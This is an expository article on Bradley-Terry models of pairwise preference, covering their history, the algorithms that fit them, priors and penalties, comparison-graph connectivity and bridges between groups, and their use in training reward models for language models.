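# Bradley-Terry models of preference across groups, and their use as reward models

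## Pairwise comparisons and what a group can be

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of pairwise comparisons, in which someone looks at two items and picks the better one. It uses these judgments to assign each item a number, and the numbers for any two items give the probability that a judge will prefer one to the other. Statisticians have applied it to chess players, wines, fonts, academic journals and universities. Developers of language models use it to turn people's preferences between answers into a training signal.

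In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) recommends pairwise comparisons for experiments with no natural measuring scale, especially those on taste, smell, colour and sound, where a judge copes better with a few samples at a time. A taster may not know whether a soup deserves a six or a seven but still know at once which of two soups is better. Bradley's example is a taste test of four versions of one product. Tasters compared version 1 with version 2 in 140 trials and chose version 2 in 112 of them. Most other pairs had around sixty trials each, and nobody compared version 3 with version 4.

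### The model

Attach to each item *i* a positive number pᵢ, its strength. The chance that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* is then

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of comparisons. Strengths of 300 and 100 give the same 75%, so the win rate depends only on the ratio of the strengths.

It is often easier to work with the logarithm of the strength, uᵢ = log pᵢ, which from here on is the item's score. In terms of scores the formula becomes

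P(i over j) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ maps any real number to a number between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 1/2. In the example, the scores are log 3 ≈ 1.10 and log 1 = 0, so the gap is 1.10 and σ(1.10) is again 75%. The gap is also the logarithm of the odds, here 3 to 1. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the gap nor the probability. A constant added to every score in a set is called an offset, and it cannot be determined from comparisons within the set.

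Ten items make 45 pairs, and without a model each pair would need its own probability. The Bradley-Terry model needs only nine free numbers, which are the ten scores minus one arbitrary offset. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the general count as n − 1 numbers in place of n(n − 1)/2. With fewer numbers to estimate, the model can also predict comparisons that never took place. Bradley's fitted strengths for the taste test are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so version 3 should beat version 4 about 62% of the time, although no taster compared the two.

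### History

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone described how to place handwriting specimens or children's drawings on a scale using only comparisons. His formula closely resembles the one above, which came from Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician better known for set theory. Zermelo wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs meet more often than others. In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929), he treated rating players as a problem in probability and tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924.

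Hardly anyone followed up Zermelo's paper. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928* (the note dates the paper a year earlier), observes that the statisticians who revived the subject in the 1950s did not cite Zermelo and may not have known of his paper. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula independently in 1952, and it is named after them. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice, which is why some authors write "Bradley-Terry-Luce". The Elo ratings used in tournament chess are also based on the formula.

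### Noisy impressions

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect some two dozen justifications for this formula in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. The most relevant one here starts from Thurstone's observation that the same person, shown the same pair twice, does not always make the same choice.

In Thurstone's model, each item *i* has a fixed score uᵢ, but on each occasion the judge receives a noisy impression of it, uᵢ + εᵢ, and picks the item with the larger impression. Thurstone assumed that the noise was normally distributed. This was partly a matter of definition, because he spaced the psychological scale to make the fluctuations normal and left alternative distributions to be tested by experiment. In the simplest version, his Case V, the noise has the same standard deviation s for every item. If the noise is also independent across items, the probability that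 *i* beats *j* is Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ)/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The Bradley-Terry formula comes from the same story with a different noise, the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Write Fᵢ(x) for the chance that the impression of item *i* is at most x. With Gumbel noise,

Fᵢ(x) = exp(−pᵢ e^(−x)), where pᵢ = e^(uᵢ).

Item *i* wins when its impression lands at some value x and the impression of *j* falls below x. Adding up over all values of x,

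P(i over j) = ∫ Fⱼ(x) Fᵢ′(x) dx = ∫ pᵢ e^(−x) exp(−(pᵢ + pⱼ) e^(−x)) dx.

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns the integral into ∫₀^∞ pᵢ exp(−(pᵢ + pⱼ)t) dt, which equals pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ).

Each kind of noise has a rationale. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, it tends towards the normal distribution. If it is the largest of them, it tends towards the Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimulus. Hamilton and colleagues trace this argument to Thompson and Singh (1967). It is hard to see how anyone would check whether a person's impression of an essay is an average or a maximum.

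The choice between the Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's Case V matters little in practice. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds in the Bradley-Terry model multiply to 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, so A beats C 90% of the time. Thurstone's Case V gives 91%, a difference that only a large experiment could detect.

Pairwise data cannot identify the noise distribution, even in principle. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proves that distributions other than the Gumbel, though none of them natural, give exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities for pairs. Ruling them out requires judges to choose from sets of three as well, and even then the result assumes that the noise is independent from item to item. Pairwise data also cannot reveal noise that the two items share. Thurstone gives the example of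 a judge in a generous mood, to whom both handwriting specimens look a little better than usual. If the mood lifts both impressions equally, it cancels when the judge compares them. A good fit to pairwise data therefore provides very little evidence about anything except score differences.

### What the model takes for granted

The Bradley-Terry model's strongest assumption is that one number per item is enough. This implies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. With rates of 60% and 70%, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry is more specific and predicts about 78%. Thurstone's Case V also satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Rock-paper-scissors violates it, and no set of scores can represent the game, because rock would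 need a higher score than scissors, scissors a higher score than paper, and paper a higher score than rock. Fitted to a balanced record of such games, a Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even chance in every contest, although the winner is always certain.

The usual fitting methods also assume that comparisons are independent given the scores. This assumption fails, for example, when a taster's palate is still dull from the last sample. Fang and colleagues add the less obvious condition that the choice of which pairs to compare should be unrelated to the items' strengths, and they doubt that this holds in many real networks of comparisons.

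According to Bradley, these assumptions don't often fail badly enough to matter for consumer products. In the taste test, the fitted model implies 24 wins for version 1 over version 2, against 28 observed, and a formal test of fit gives no cause for concern. Bradley reports that the model usually fits well in food research, and that when it doesn't, some of the items often have a characteristic that the others lack, so judges compare those items on a different basis. Bradley is one of the model's inventors, and his experience was with products that differed in fairly simple ways. It is weaker evidence about essays or political opinions, which people can value for several unrelated reasons.

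Luce's choice axiom extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to menus of any size. Under the axiom, if a menu S is part of a larger menu T, the chance of choosing an item *i* from S equals the chance of choosing *i* from T divided by the chance of choosing any member of S from T. It follows that each item *i* has a strength pᵢ, and that a person picks *i* from S with probability pᵢ divided by the sum of the strengths in S. For a menu of two, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The odds between two items therefore stay the same whatever else is on the menu.

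The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out a problem with Luce's axiom in 1960. In the standard example, a traveller takes a car half the time and a blue bus half the time. The operator then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. Under Luce's axiom, all three options have equal strength, so the traveller now drives a third of the time. A sensible traveller would still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. EPFL's *Nested logit models* presents the nested logit model as the solution to this paradox. The model can produce the sensible result by grouping the two buses together before comparing them with the car.

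*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives a version with a train and three buses. When the traveller has only the train and one bus to choose from, each bus is chosen over the train 60% of the time. When all four are available, the traveller might take the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. Applying Luce's rule to the same pairwise figures gives the train a probability of 18%.

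In the example of the car and two buses, every pairwise probability is one half, and a Bradley-Terry model with three equal scores fits them perfectly. No amount of pairwise data would reveal the problem, which appears only when someone uses the scores to predict a choice among all three. Duplicates cause this problem only when some options are duplicated more than others, as with two buses and one car. Yellott imagines a host who offers coffee, tea or milk, then sets out the same number of identical cups of each. The total chance of choosing coffee should not change, and under Luce's axiom it does not.

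The Plackett-Luce model applies the same rule repeatedly to produce a whole ranking. A judge picks the best item from the full set, then the best of what remains, and so on. For items of strength 3, 2 and 1, the chance of ranking them in that order is 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. With only two items, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

### What kind of number a score is

A league table without its points column shows the order of the teams but not the distances between them. On the Celsius scale, distances are meaningful, and the gap between 10 and 20 degrees equals the gap between 20 and 30. But its zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Weight has a meaningful zero, so 20 kilograms is twice as heavy as 10.

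Like temperatures on a thermometer, Bradley-Terry scores have meaningful differences but an arbitrary zero. The difference between two items' scores is the log-odds that one is preferred to the other. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reproduces a 1952 passage in which Bradley and Terry advise anyone interested in differences between items to work with the logarithms. Some analysts set the average score to zero, and others set one item's score to zero and measure the rest from there. Thurstone did the latter, remarking that the origin of the scale was arbitrary. A positive score therefore does not mean that an item is good. Four undrinkable soups and four excellent ones would receive the same scores if tasters preferred one soup to another at the same rates within each set.

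The unit of the scores also depends on how noisy the judging is. Suppose that each item has some underlying value v, and that the log-odds of preferring item i to item j equal β(vᵢ − vⱼ), where the scale β is smaller when judging is noisier. Halving β and doubling every value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons determine only the product of the two. A score gap of 1.10 means that these judges, under these conditions, prefer one item by 3 to 1. A more careless panel with the same underlying values would produce a smaller gap.

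### Reward models

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train the network so that σ(r₁ − r₂) matches the choices people made, where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two responses. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward in place of the score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses to which the network gives high rewards. Unlike a table of scores, which covers only the items in it, the network computes rewards from the text and so, as Fang and colleagues note, can also predict preferences between responses that no judge has seen.

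### Three meanings of "group"

The word "group" turns up in this literature in three senses, and different things go wrong in each.

A group can be a comparison group, which is a set of items that judges compare only with one another. The usual example is the set of responses to one prompt. Judges compare a poem about autumn with other poems about autumn, but not with an answer to a question about tax. Adding 5 to the reward of every poem would not change the probability of any recorded comparison, so the comparisons alone cannot show whether the best poem is better than the best tax answer.

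A group can also be a set of people whose judgments someone pools. In a small example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge preferred diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second preferred it in seven of ten. Pooled, diet 1 won eight of twenty comparisons, which makes it look mildly unpopular and describes neither judge's preference. Thurstone had already warned that his method was safe for a group of judges only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the items.

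Finally, the things being compared may be groups. A tennis doubles match, for example, compares two pairs of players. The Bradley-Terry formula can give each pair a score, but estimating each player's contribution requires a further assumption about how the two players' strengths combine.

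## How scores are fitted to comparisons

The standard way to fit a Bradley-Terry model is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed wins and losses as probable as possible. Let wᵢⱼ be the number of times item *i* beat item *j*, and let nᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ be the number of times judges compared the two. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product

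L = ∏ (pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ))^(wᵢⱼ)

over all ordered pairs of items. Statisticians call L the likelihood when they hold the record fixed and vary the strengths. Its logarithm is easier to handle:

log L = Σ wᵢⱼ log σ(uᵢ − uⱼ).

Each term in this sum is a concave function of the scores, meaning that it never curves upwards. The sum is then concave too, so it has no false peaks, and any point where all its slopes are zero is a maximum. The slope with respect to uᵢ is

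Σⱼ wᵢⱼ − Σⱼ nᵢⱼ pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The first sum is the number of comparisons that item *i* won. The second is the number it should win on average, given the strengths and the opponents it faced. At the maximum, the two are equal for every item.

Suppose that A beats B in three of four comparisons, B beats C in three of four, and nobody compares A with C. A has three wins, B has four and C has one. Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 reproduce these totals, since A should win 4 × 9/12 = 3 comparisons, B should win 4 × 3/12 + 4 × 3/4 = 4, and C should win 4 × 1/4 = 1. B has the most wins but ranks below A because B won most of them against the weakest item. These strengths imply that A would beat C 9/10 = 90% of the time. With only eight comparisons, this prediction is very uncertain, and the usual approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to over 99%.

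### Zermelo's iteration

The equations for the maximum usually have no closed-form solution, because each item's strength depends on the strengths of its opponents. Zermelo rearranged them as

pᵢ = Wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)],

where Wᵢ is the total number of wins of item *i*. To use this formula, start with any positive strengths, such as 1 for every item. Put the current strengths into the right-hand side, take the result as the new strength of item *i*, and move on to the next item. Repeat the whole pass until the strengths stop changing, apart from an overall factor that one can fix by any convention.

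In the example, the first update for A gives 3/(4/2) = 1.5. The update for B then gives 4/(4/2.5 + 4/2) ≈ 1.11, and the one for C gives about 0.53. The ratio of A's strength to C's should end up at 9. It is 2.8 after one pass, 4.9 after two, 6.4 after three and still only 8.6 after seven.

The statistician David Hunter analysed this procedure in 2004 as a minorization-maximization algorithm. Such an algorithm replaces a difficult function with an easier one that touches it at the current point and lies below it everywhere else. Moving to the peak of the easier function can therefore never lower the original. Here the log-likelihood is

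log L = Σᵢ Wᵢ log pᵢ − Σ nᵢⱼ log(pᵢ + pⱼ),

where the second sum counts each pair once. The difficulty is the term log(pᵢ + pⱼ), which ties the two strengths together. Write qᵢ for the current strengths. A logarithm lies below its tangent lines, so

log(pᵢ + pⱼ) ≤ log(qᵢ + qⱼ) + (pᵢ + pⱼ)/(qᵢ + qⱼ) − 1.

Substituting the right-hand side gives a function in which no term involves more than one strength. The part that involves pᵢ is Wᵢ log pᵢ − pᵢ Σⱼ nᵢⱼ/(qᵢ + qⱼ), and it peaks at pᵢ = Wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ/(qᵢ + qⱼ)], which is Zermelo's update.

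### A faster iteration

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, starts from the same equations but groups the terms differently. At the maximum,

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pⱼ/(pᵢ + pⱼ) = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ).

On the left, each win of item *i* counts in proportion to the probability that *i* would have lost. On the right, each loss counts in proportion to the probability that *i* would have won. An item has the right strength when its surprising wins balance its surprising losses. Solving for the pᵢ in the numerator on the right gives the update

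pᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ pⱼ/(pᵢ + pⱼ)] / Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ)].

In the example, the first pass gives strengths of 3, 1.8 and 0.6. The second gives 5.4, 1.8 and 0.6, which are already in the correct ratio of 9 to 3 to 1.

Newman compared the two iterations on real and simulated data. Both ran until every item's chance of beating an average opponent was within one in a million of its final value.

| Data | Items | Comparisons | Passes, Zermelo | Passes, Newman | Speed-up |
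|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated players | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1,270 | 12 | 104 times |
| Photographs, judged by age | 9,097 | 247,531 | 911 | 22 | 41 times |
| Captive wolves, by dominance | 15 | 10,382 | 2,410 | 145 | 17 times |
| American football teams | 32 | 35,741 | 49 | 15 | 3.4 times |

This cut the running time for the photographs from over eight minutes to eleven seconds on an ordinary computer. Newman proved that the iteration always reaches the maximum when one exists, but had only numerical evidence that it was faster.

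Han, Lu and Xu (2026) showed in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that the speed depends on updating the items one at a time. Suppose A has beaten B three times out of four. Newman's formula sets A's strength to three times B's, and B's to a third of A's. If both start at 1 and change together, they become 3 and 1/3, then return to 1 and 1, so the ratio alternates between 9 and 1 and never settles at 3. If A changes first and B is then calculated from A's new value, the ratio is correct after one pass. Han and colleagues prove that one-at-a-time updating always converges from a starting point near the solution, and that Newman's version is the fastest of a family of iterations, but only for an idealised record in which the items fall into two sets and judges only compare items from different sets.

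### Logistic regression

One can also fit the model without a special algorithm, because it is a form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The analyst gives each comparison a row of data with one column per item, enters 1 for the first item, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest, and records whether the first item won. A logistic regression without an intercept then estimates one coefficient per column, which is that item's score. Adding the same constant to every score still changes no prediction, so the analyst drops one column, which sets that item's score to zero.

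Fang and colleagues note that the Elo update used in chess is a step of stochastic gradient ascent on the Bradley-Terry likelihood, using one game at a time. When *i* beats *j*, the derivative of that game's log-likelihood with respect to the winner's score is 1 − σ(uᵢ − uⱼ). Elo adds a fixed multiple of this amount to the winner's score and subtracts the same amount from the loser's. A favourite expected to win 90% of the time gains 0.1 times the multiple for winning, and an underdog who beats that favourite gains 0.9 times the multiple. Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, unlike scores fitted to all the games at once.

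### Rank Centrality

Spectral methods estimate strengths from a random walk over the items. In Negahban, Oh and Shah's Rank Centrality, the walker moves from item *i* to item *j* with a probability proportional to the share of their comparisons that *j* won. The walker therefore tends to move towards stronger items, and the long-run share of time it spends at each item estimates that item's strength.

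The method works because the walker moves from *i* to *j* as often as from *j* to *i* when its share of time at each item is proportional to the item's true strength. Both rates are then proportional to pᵢ × pⱼ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). In the example with A, B and C, a walker at B is three times as likely to step to A as a walker at A is to step to B, so the walker spends three times as long at A as at B. The same ratio holds for B and C, which again gives scores of 9, 3 and 1. When the observed rates do not fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood generally give different scores.

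### When no scores fit

Now suppose that judges also compare A with C four times, and each wins twice. A has five wins in total, B has four and C has three. The maximum-likelihood scores are about 0.343 for A, 0 for B and −0.343 for C. The fitted model gives A a 58.5% chance of beating B, compared with an observed rate of 75%, and a 66.5% chance of beating C, compared with an observed rate of 50%. It reproduces A's total of five wins, since 4 × 0.585 + 4 × 0.665 = 5, but doesn't match either observed rate.

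The fitted scores depend only on each item's total wins and the number of times each pair was compared. If A and B instead split their comparisons 2 to 2, B and C do the same, and A beats C 3 to 1, the totals are again five, four and three. The scores are therefore identical, although A now does best against C rather than against B.

If 75%, 75% and 50% were the true rates, no set of scores could reproduce them. Going from A to B to C and back to A, the score differences must cancel:

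(u_A − u_B) + (u_B − u_C) + (u_C − u_A) = 0.

Each score difference should equal the log-odds of the corresponding preference. Here the log-odds are log 3, log 3 and 0, which add up to about 2.2 rather than zero. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states the general result for a connected comparison graph, whose points are items and whose links are the pairs that judges compared. Scores can reproduce the preferences if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle in this graph. When this condition holds, we can give one item a score of zero and find every other score by adding up log-odds along a path from it, because all paths to an item give the same total. The original example had no cycle, so scores could match any two observed rates perfectly.

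Real samples almost never satisfy the condition exactly, even when the model is true. In the example with twelve comparisons, the sum of 2.2 has a standard error of about 1.9, so chance could easily explain it. With thousands of comparisons per pair, the same sum would rule the model out.

When preferences are weak and the condition fails, the fitted scores are close to a weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds. If every pair is compared equally often, each item's least-squares score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of items. In the example, A's score is (log 3)/3 ≈ 0.366, close to the exact 0.343. Cyclic patterns cancel out of these sums, so they don't affect the scores.

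The resulting ranking can contradict the majorities. In an example from Xing, A beats B about 60% of the time, A beats C about 60% of the time, and B beats C about 88% of the time. Ranking by head-to-head majorities gives the order A, B, C. But if judges compare each pair equally often, the fit puts B first, because B's large margin over C gives it more total wins than A.

Xing also tested the condition on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models. Dropping ties and sparsely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. In simulated votes from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, they made up 2.5% on average and rarely reached the observed share (p = 0.008), so no single set of scores explains these votes. Still, using scores in place of the observed rates loses only about 0.003 bits per vote,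 compared with the one bit carried by the result of an even contest. The evidence for cycles also weakens to p = 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each model. The votes cover many prompts and many people, and pooling over either could produce cycles.

### Infinite scores

Suppose A beats B in all five of their comparisons. If A's chance of winning is q, the likelihood is q⁵, which is largest at q = 1. No finite score gap gives a probability of 1, so the estimated gap is infinite. Likewise, any item that has never lost gets a score of infinity, however many opponents it has faced, and any item that has never won gets minus infinity.

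Lester Ford Jr. gave the exact condition for a finite and unique solution in 1957. For every division of the items into two non-empty sets, some item in each set must have beaten some item in the other. Suppose instead that items in one set have been compared with items in the other and have never lost. Adding the same amount to every score in the undefeated set leaves the comparisons within it unchanged and makes its wins over the other set more probable. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as the amount grows, and no finite scores maximize it. If no comparisons link the two sets, adding the amount doesn't change the likelihood, so the gap between the sets is undetermined. The next section covers this case and the milder one where only a few comparisons link the sets.

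The algorithms behave differently when the condition fails. Newman's formula has the item's losses in the denominator, so an undefeated item gets infinite strength on the first pass. With Zermelo's formula, its strength grows on each pass and never converges. Analysts sometimes remove the items that prevent a fit, as Newman did with three of 66 vervet monkeys in a set of dominance records. However, the removed items may be the strongest or weakest of all.

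### Priors and penalties

The alternative is to assume that extreme scores are unlikely. Newman points out that maximum likelihood in effect treats every score as equally plausible beforehand, however large. A better prior assumes that an item's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This prior has the same effect on the fit as giving each item one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against an opponent with a score of zero. In the example of five wins to none, the fitted scores are then log 3 and −log 3, and A's chance of winning is 90% instead of 100%. Newman's iteration still works with the extra games, though its advantage over Zermelo's on the simulated data falls from 104 times to 8.5 times.

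Glickman (2026) develops this idea in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*. Glickman calls the fictitious opponent a "phantom player" and lets the analyst give its games more or less weight. Fixing the phantom's score at zero also determines the offset. Glickman's other method adds δ wins and δ losses to the record of every pair, where δ is a small number. The analyst can choose δ by deciding how likely a player should be to win again after a single win. With no other evidence, the fitted chance is (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ), so an analyst who wants it to be 75% would set δ = 0.5. Five straight wins would then imply a chance of about 92%.

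The most common penalty is the ridge, which subtracts λ Σ uᵢ² from the log-likelihood. This is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero. At the new maximum,

2λuᵢ = (observed wins of *i*) − (expected wins of *i*).

Expected wins no longer match observed wins. An item with a positive score has won more often than the fitted model predicts, and the gap grows with its score. The gap cannot exceed the number of comparisons the item took part in, so its score is always finite. Total observed wins equal total expected wins across all items, so the scores add up to zero.

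In *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) prove that, with the ridge penalty, an extra win never lowers an item's score and a single comparison can move the scores only by a limited amount. They developed this theory for Tournesol, an online platform where people compare videos and where a careless click should not change the ranking much.

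Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, proposes four tests for a fair prior:

- Swapping the names of two items should make no difference.
- Swapping wins and losses throughout should only reverse the scores.
- The prior should be a genuine probability distribution, with a total probability of 1.
- Adding an item that nobody has compared should not change what the prior implies about the others.

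Two of the priors that Whelan considers pass all four tests: the normal prior behind the ridge, and a family of bell-shaped distributions that includes the phantom player's. Adding fictitious games between every pair of items fails the last test, because a new item with no real comparisons would add fictitious games against all the others and pull their scores together.

Regularization can matter even when the ordinary fit exists. Glickman fitted the model to all 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season. The ordinary fit gave Milwaukee, the strongest team, a 79.7% chance of beating Colorado, the weakest. Glickman then chose the phantom player's weight by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to nine tenths of the games and checking its predictions on the rest. The best weight was 40, which is equivalent to adding 80 games against an average opponent to each team's 162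 real games and counting half of them as wins. With this weight, Milwaukee's chance against Colorado fell to 70.8%, though the two teams still ranked first and last.

The prior affects the score of an undefeated item much more. The comparisons show that the item is probably strong, but they set no upper limit on its strength. Its score is finite only because of the penalty, and a weaker penalty would raise it.

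### How many comparisons are enough

The number of comparisons needed for a single pair depends on how close the two items are. When they are nearly even, *n* comparisons give an estimate of the score gap with a standard error of about 2/√n, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many comparisons. Suppose the better item wins 55% of the time, a score gap of 0.2. A lower bound from Xing shows that no method can identify the better item with at most a 5% chance of error using fewer than 82 comparisons. Picking the item with more wins takes about 270.

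Comparing every pair is impractical when there are many items, so it matters how many pairs judges can skip. The standard theory assumes that each possible pair is compared independently with probability *p*. If *p* is much below (log n)/n, where *n* is now the number of items, some items will probably have no comparisons, and no method can place them. Fang and colleagues report that an early proof for sparse data required *p* to be of the order of (log n)³/n to show that the largest error in any score shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. Sharper proofs lowered the requirement to the order of (log n)/n, which matches the threshold for connecting the items. The result holds for maximum likelihood with or without a ridge penalty, and a version of it holds for Rank Centrality.

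A set of 1,000 items has 499,500 possible pairs. Comparing each pair with probability (log n)³/n would mean comparing about 165,000 of them. With probability (log n)/n, it would mean about 3,450, or roughly seven opponents per item. These figures show the rate of growth and leave out constant factors, so they don't give the number of comparisons a particular study needs. At a probability of exactly (log n)/n, about one item would still be expected to have no opponent.

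The theory also assumes that the pairs are a random sample from one well-mixed set, which Fang and colleagues describe as often inappropriate for real networks. In tennis, for example, players from different decades rarely or never meet, so even with thousands of matches, the comparison between eras can depend on a few players with long careers.

The survey lists about 136,000 comparisons among 53 models for Chatbot Arena, which is ample. Data for training language models can be far sparser. HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between responses, has about 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses. On average, each response appears in one comparison, where it either wins or loses, so fitting a separate score to each response would make almost every score infinite. Reward models avoid this because one set of parameters produces all the scores.

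## Putting separate groups of items on one scale

Suppose judges compare A with B and C with D, but never compare an item from one pair with an item from the other. A beats B 75% of the time, and C beats D 90% of the time. These rates determine two score gaps, 1.10 between A and B and 2.20 between C and D. Adding any number t to the scores of both C and D changes neither gap, so the model gives every comparison that took place the same probability as before. But the predicted probability that A beats C changes with t, and can be anything between 0 and 1.

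*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) concludes that there is no basis for ranking the items in one set against those in another without comparisons between the two sets. It credits Kendall (1955) with the minimum requirement for any design, that the comparisons connect all the items.

### Conventions that look like measurements

An analyst who fits the two groups separately still has to put the zero somewhere in each. Three common conventions give three different answers about A and C:

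| Convention within each group | A | B | C | D | Implied chance that C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores sum to zero | 0.55 | −0.55 | 1.10 | −1.10 | 63% |
| Weakest item at zero | 1.10 | 0 | 2.20 | 0 | 75% |
| Strongest item at zero | 0 | −1.10 | 0 | −2.20 | 50% |

All three fit the comparisons equally well. When the comparison graph is connected, the choice of convention doesn't matter because it shifts every score by the same amount. Fang and colleagues state that a constraint such as "sum to zero" identifies the scores only on a connected graph. Two unlinked groups have two free offsets, and a single constraint across all four items removes only one. Applying the constraint within each group removes both, but assumes that the two groups are equally good on average.

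Software can make this assumption without the analyst noticing. A ridge penalty makes the fitted scores sum to zero within each unlinked group, as it does for a single connected set. Gradient ascent on a table of scores that all start at zero gives the same result, because each comparison raises one score by as much as it lowers another. Adding a phantom player, or fictitious wins and losses between every pair of items, links the groups through invented comparisons. The 2014 paper instead adds a small number of wins only to pairs that judges compared, so unlinked groups stay unlinked.

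### What one bridge does

Suppose that judges also compare B with C, n times, and that C's true chance of winning is p. This pair is a bridge, the only link between the two groups. No cycle passes through it, so the fitted model reproduces its observed win rate exactly, and the estimated gap between B and C is the log-odds of that rate. The win rate has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), and near p the log-odds change 1/(p(1−p)) times as fast as the rate does. The offset between the groups therefore has a standard error of approximately

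1 / √(n p(1−p)).

For evenly matched items, the standard error of the estimated offset is 1.0 at n = 4 and 0.2 at n = 100. If each item wins half the comparisons, the usual 95% interval for C's chance of beating B runs from 12% to 88% with four comparisons and from 40% to 60% with a hundred. Lopsided pairs need more comparisons for the same precision. At p = 0.9, a hundred comparisons give a standard error of 0.33, and it takes about 278 to reach 0.2. If C wins every time, Ford's condition fails and the estimated offset is infinite.

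Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the comparison graph as an electrical network. Each compared pair is a resistor with resistance 1/(n p(1−p)), where n is the number of comparisons and p is the probability that one item beats the other. The squared standard error of the gap between any two items is approximately the resistance of the whole network between them. If judges compare each pair in the example a hundred times, and B and C are evenly matched, the resistances are 0.053 for A and B, 0.040 for the bridge between B and C, and 0.111 for C and D. The total between A and D is 0.204, which gives a standard error of 0.45. Unlimited comparisons inside the two groups would reduce the standard error only to 0.2. Errors also accumulate across bridges, so if ten groups stand in a row, each with a bridge of this quality to the next, the standard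 error from one end to the other is at least 0.6.

Extra comparisons never raise the resistance between two items. A second bridge of the same quality between the two groups, joining other items whose scores are already well known, would cut the standard error of the offset from 0.2 to 0.14. It would also create a cycle, so the analyst could check whether both bridges imply the same offset. The analyst can't make this check with only one bridge. If judges mark B down for a reason that applies only when it is compared with C, the error carries over to every comparison between the groups, and the standard error doesn't reflect it.

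A bridge is enough to put two groups on one scale only because differences in Bradley-Terry scores add up along a path of comparisons. If A and C each beat B 75% of the time, the model makes A and C equal. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, consider a weaker model in which the better item wins with the same probability, say 75%, however much better it is. B is then the worst of the three, but either A or C could be the best, and no number of comparisons with B would show which. They prove that under the weaker model, many common comparison graphs leave the order of some items undetermined in this way, even though the graphs are connected.

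### Many groups with few links

Sports leagues often schedule many games within divisions and few between them. Yan, Xu and Yang (2011) analyse two designs of this kind in *Grouped Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model*.

In the denser design, the groups are arranged in a row. Judges compare every pair within a group, and every item with every item in the next group. With K groups of equal size, this covers 2/K of all between-group pairs. For 100 items in five groups of 20, judges compare 1,600 of the 4,000 between-group pairs, which is more than the 950 pairs within groups, even though the design is called sparse. Yan and colleagues prove that the largest relative error in the estimated strengths shrinks to zero as the number of items grows, even if judges compare each pair only once. The errors also approach a normal distribution with a known variance, which justifies the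 usual confidence intervals. Both results require a fixed number of groups and a limit on how fast the range of strengths can grow.

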